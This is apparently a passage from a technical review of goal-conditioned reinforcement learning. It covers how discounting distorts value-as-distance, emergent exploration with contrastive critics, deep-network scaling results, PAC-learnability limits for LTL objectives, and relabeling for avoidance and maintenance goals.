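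The measure also becomes less sensitive farther from the goal. At 500 steps, being one step closer is worth about 0.00004. If the network's estimates are off by 0.1, it can't reliably rank neighbouring states more than about 115 steps from the goal. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) derives the same kind of decline for the gap between success and failure. With γ raised to 0.999, being one step closer is still worth 0.61 at 500 steps, but the values then range from −1,000 to 0. That range is 20 times wider, which makes the values harder for a network to fit accurately.

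*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) treats k steps as one. Large values of k preserve the differences between distant states but blur nearby ones, and small values do the reverse. The method trains one value function for many values of k and gives more weight to those that show a clear advantage for an action. Its average success rate on OGBench was 25 percentage points higher than HIQL's, a relative gain of 73%, which implies a rise from about 34% to 59%.

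Chance complicates the reading of a value as a distance. If T is the number of steps before arrival, and $\gamma^T$ counts as 0 when the agent never arrives, the value becomes

$$V = -\frac{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]}{1-\gamma}$$

Chowdhury and colleagues interpret $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ as the chance of reaching the goal if every step carries a risk of 1 − γ that the episode ends. That chance depends on both how likely the agent is to ever reach the goal and how many steps it takes, and the value alone can't separate the two. With γ = 0.98, a value of −20 could mean that the agent is certain to arrive after about 25 steps, or that it has a 60% chance of being at the goal already and a 40% chance of never getting there. Jeon and Lee can convert values into distances because they assume a deterministic environment.

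An agent with perfectly accurate values may therefore still choose a risky action. In the two-route example with γ = 0.9, the risky action is worth 0.5 and a safe route of n steps is worth $0.9^{n-1}$. A three-step safe route is worth more than the risky action, but a safe route of eight or more steps is worth less, so the agent maximizes its objective by taking the risk. This preference comes from discounting rather than hindsight bias, so correcting the relabeling will not remove it. A user who cares more about arriving reliably than quickly needs a γ closer to 1, and should measure success rates and arrival times separately.

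### Hard goals with little guidance

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, found that an agent can achieve a spread of goals without help from a person, such as a set of easier goals to practise on. They gave the agent one observation of the state they wanted it to reach and commanded that goal in every episode. The agent learned with a contrastive critic, so it needed no reward.

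In three of the tasks, a simulated robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to find its way through a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded at any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes each, or at the maze in 400,000. The learning agents first succeeded after these numbers of episodes, averaged over five seeds:

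| Task | Episodes before the first success |
|---|---|
| Lid on box | 3,197 |
| Block to other bin | 9,329 |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 |
| Peg in hole | 15,895 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the agents' success. Given 600,000 failures, the random policy's success rate on the peg task is very probably below one in 200,000. At that rate, it would have at most about an 8% chance of succeeding even once in 15,895 episodes. The agents learned to move the gripper, then push the object, then pick it up before their first success. They also did better than agents that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

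Liu and colleagues used a single goal only to collect data. They still trained the policy on many goals from the recordings, and performance fell when they trained it on the hard goal alone. Their result therefore need not contradict the 2017 finding that HER learned more slowly when every episode had the same target.

SAC with HER rarely reached the goal in the same tests. The comparison is probably unfair to HER, because this baseline used rewards of 0 and 1. Zhang and Stadie found that HER does much better with rewards of −1 and 0, and Tang and Kucukelbir found the same on several reaching tasks.

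Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explored so well. A later paper from an overlapping team, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offers an answer. The critic represents each state s as a vector ψ(s), and under an idealized assumption about training, the policy in effect maximizes the discounted sum of

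$$\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)$$

which measures how similar the states it visits are to the goal. At first all states have similar vectors, so everything looks like the goal. Training then pushes the vectors of visited states away from ψ(g) as long as the attempts fail, and the agent moves on to places it has not yet ruled out. After a success, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent returns to it. This resembles the optimistic starting values that let a table learner search systematically.

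Several experiments support the account. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of a maze the same vector as the goal, the agent detoured into the patch even on its way to the real goal. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a version that stored the vectors in a table explored well without a neural network. Replacing the vectors with a separate similarity score for each pair of states made learning take about 100 times as many samples. The short vectors force states to share information, so failures in one place affect the estimates for others.

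There is no guarantee yet on how many samples the method needs, and in the worst case it could search every state. When Liu and colleagues commanded an unreachable goal in a maze, the agent headed for it, got stuck, and explored little.

Wang and colleagues tested how far deeper networks can take contrastive learning. Their agents practised on a range of goals without demonstrations, and the score is the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal:

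| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm: push, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Arm: move objects between bins | 38 | 219 |
| Ant: big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid: reach a point | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid: U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid: big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The last row shows a thousandfold improvement, but 59 steps out of 1,000 is still a poor result. The gains often came in jumps. On the basic humanoid task, a 4-layer agent fell or threw itself towards the goal, while a 16-layer agent walked there. In the U-shaped maze, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over the wall.

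When SAC and TD3, both relatives of DDPG, were combined with HER, deeper networks did not help. One plausible reason is that a contrastive critic gets more information from each example. Picking the right match out of a batch of 512 provides up to 9 bits, compared with at most one bit from a success label.

Depth also can't make up for missing experience. A deep network trained on data collected by a shallow network did as badly as a shallow one, but it did much better when a deep network collected the data. On fixed recordings, most attempts to use deeper networks brought no gain or made performance worse. These agents needed little guidance but a lot of simulated practice, between 100 and 400 million steps. Going from 4 layers to 64 raised the training time on the basic humanoid task from 1.5 hours to 11.

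### Goals without a deadline

All these goals concern a state the agent should reach within an episode. Other yes-or-no goals concern the whole future, such as "eventually reach h" or "never enter q". Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing how a system should behave over time, can express both. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which LTL goals an agent can learn with a guarantee.

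They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of satisfying the goal be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. They prove that an LTL goal is learnable in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. "Stay upright for 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "always stay upright" is not, because the pole could fall at any later time. "Eventually reach h" isn't learnable either, because an agent that hasn't reached h yet could still reach it later.

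Their proof uses two environments that look almost identical. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One action leads to h with probability p, the other leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Both h and q are permanent. The environments differ only in which action leads where. Always choosing the right action reaches h with certainty in the end, and always choosing the wrong one never does. Until the agent has seen at least one exit, it can only guess. To be right with probability 1 − δ in both environments, it needs at least

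$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 samples when p = 0.01 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. "Never enter q" fails for the same reason.

A deadline solves the problem by making the rare exits unimportant. If the agent must reach h within 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so a wrong guess barely lowers the success rate. Knowing a lower limit on the transition probabilities also helps, because it rules out the worst environments.

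Discounting works much like a deadline. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that a goal is learnable if, for any tolerance, some finite number of initial steps determines its score to within that tolerance. With γ = 0.98 and rewards of −1 and 0, rewards after step 308 can change the return by at most 0.1. The objective in HER is therefore learnable in this sense, but it differs from reaching the goal eventually, because it favours early arrival and can lead an agent to choose a risky short route over a long safe one.

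The 2021 result still applies with relabeling, because it covers every algorithm that learns from sampled transitions. In the example, an agent that has never left the starting state has achieved only "be in the starting state", so relabeling its record adds no information about where the exits lead. But the result is about guarantees across all environments, so an agent may still learn an "eventually" goal in an environment where exits are common.

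### Avoiding a state or keeping one

Relabeling fits avoidance goals less well than reaching goals because HER's predicate takes a single state, and whether the agent has ever entered q depends on its earlier states. A designer can make "avoid q for 100 steps" testable on a single state by adding to the state a step counter and a flag that records whether the agent has entered q.

Avoidance goals pose a harder problem because failures, rather than successes, are often rare. If a robot driving at random crashes in 1% of its attempts, it has plenty of successes and needs to learn from the crashes. Relabeling a crash at step 30 as a success at "no crash for 29 steps" adds another success. The label is true, but it credits the robot for steering towards the wall, and a network may generalize that credit to longer deadlines.

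Relabeling an attempt with a different region to avoid is more promising. An attempt that entered region A but stayed out of region B fails "avoid A" and meets "avoid B". If the learner scores every attempt against both goals, the failures stay in the data.

For maintenance goals such as balancing a pole, where early attempts all fail, relabeling with shorter deadlines could produce a mix of met and unmet goals. An attempt that lasts 29 steps meets the goal "upright for 20 steps", and one that lasts 12 does not. Relabeling with the pole's angle would help less, because a falling pole passes through many angles without balancing at any of them. These are inferences from how relabeling works, since the experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues all concern reaching a pattern or position, and Yang and colleagues did not test relabeling.

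Bastankhah and colleagues did test a form of avoidance by changing the agent's representation instead of its goal. They set the vector of every state in one room of a maze to the negative of the goal's vector, so the room looked as unlike the goal as possible. The agent stayed out of the room during and after training and found other routes to the goal. They call these experiments preliminary. The method does not guarantee safety, because the agent treats the room as unattractive rather than forbidden and might still cross it if every other route were much worse.
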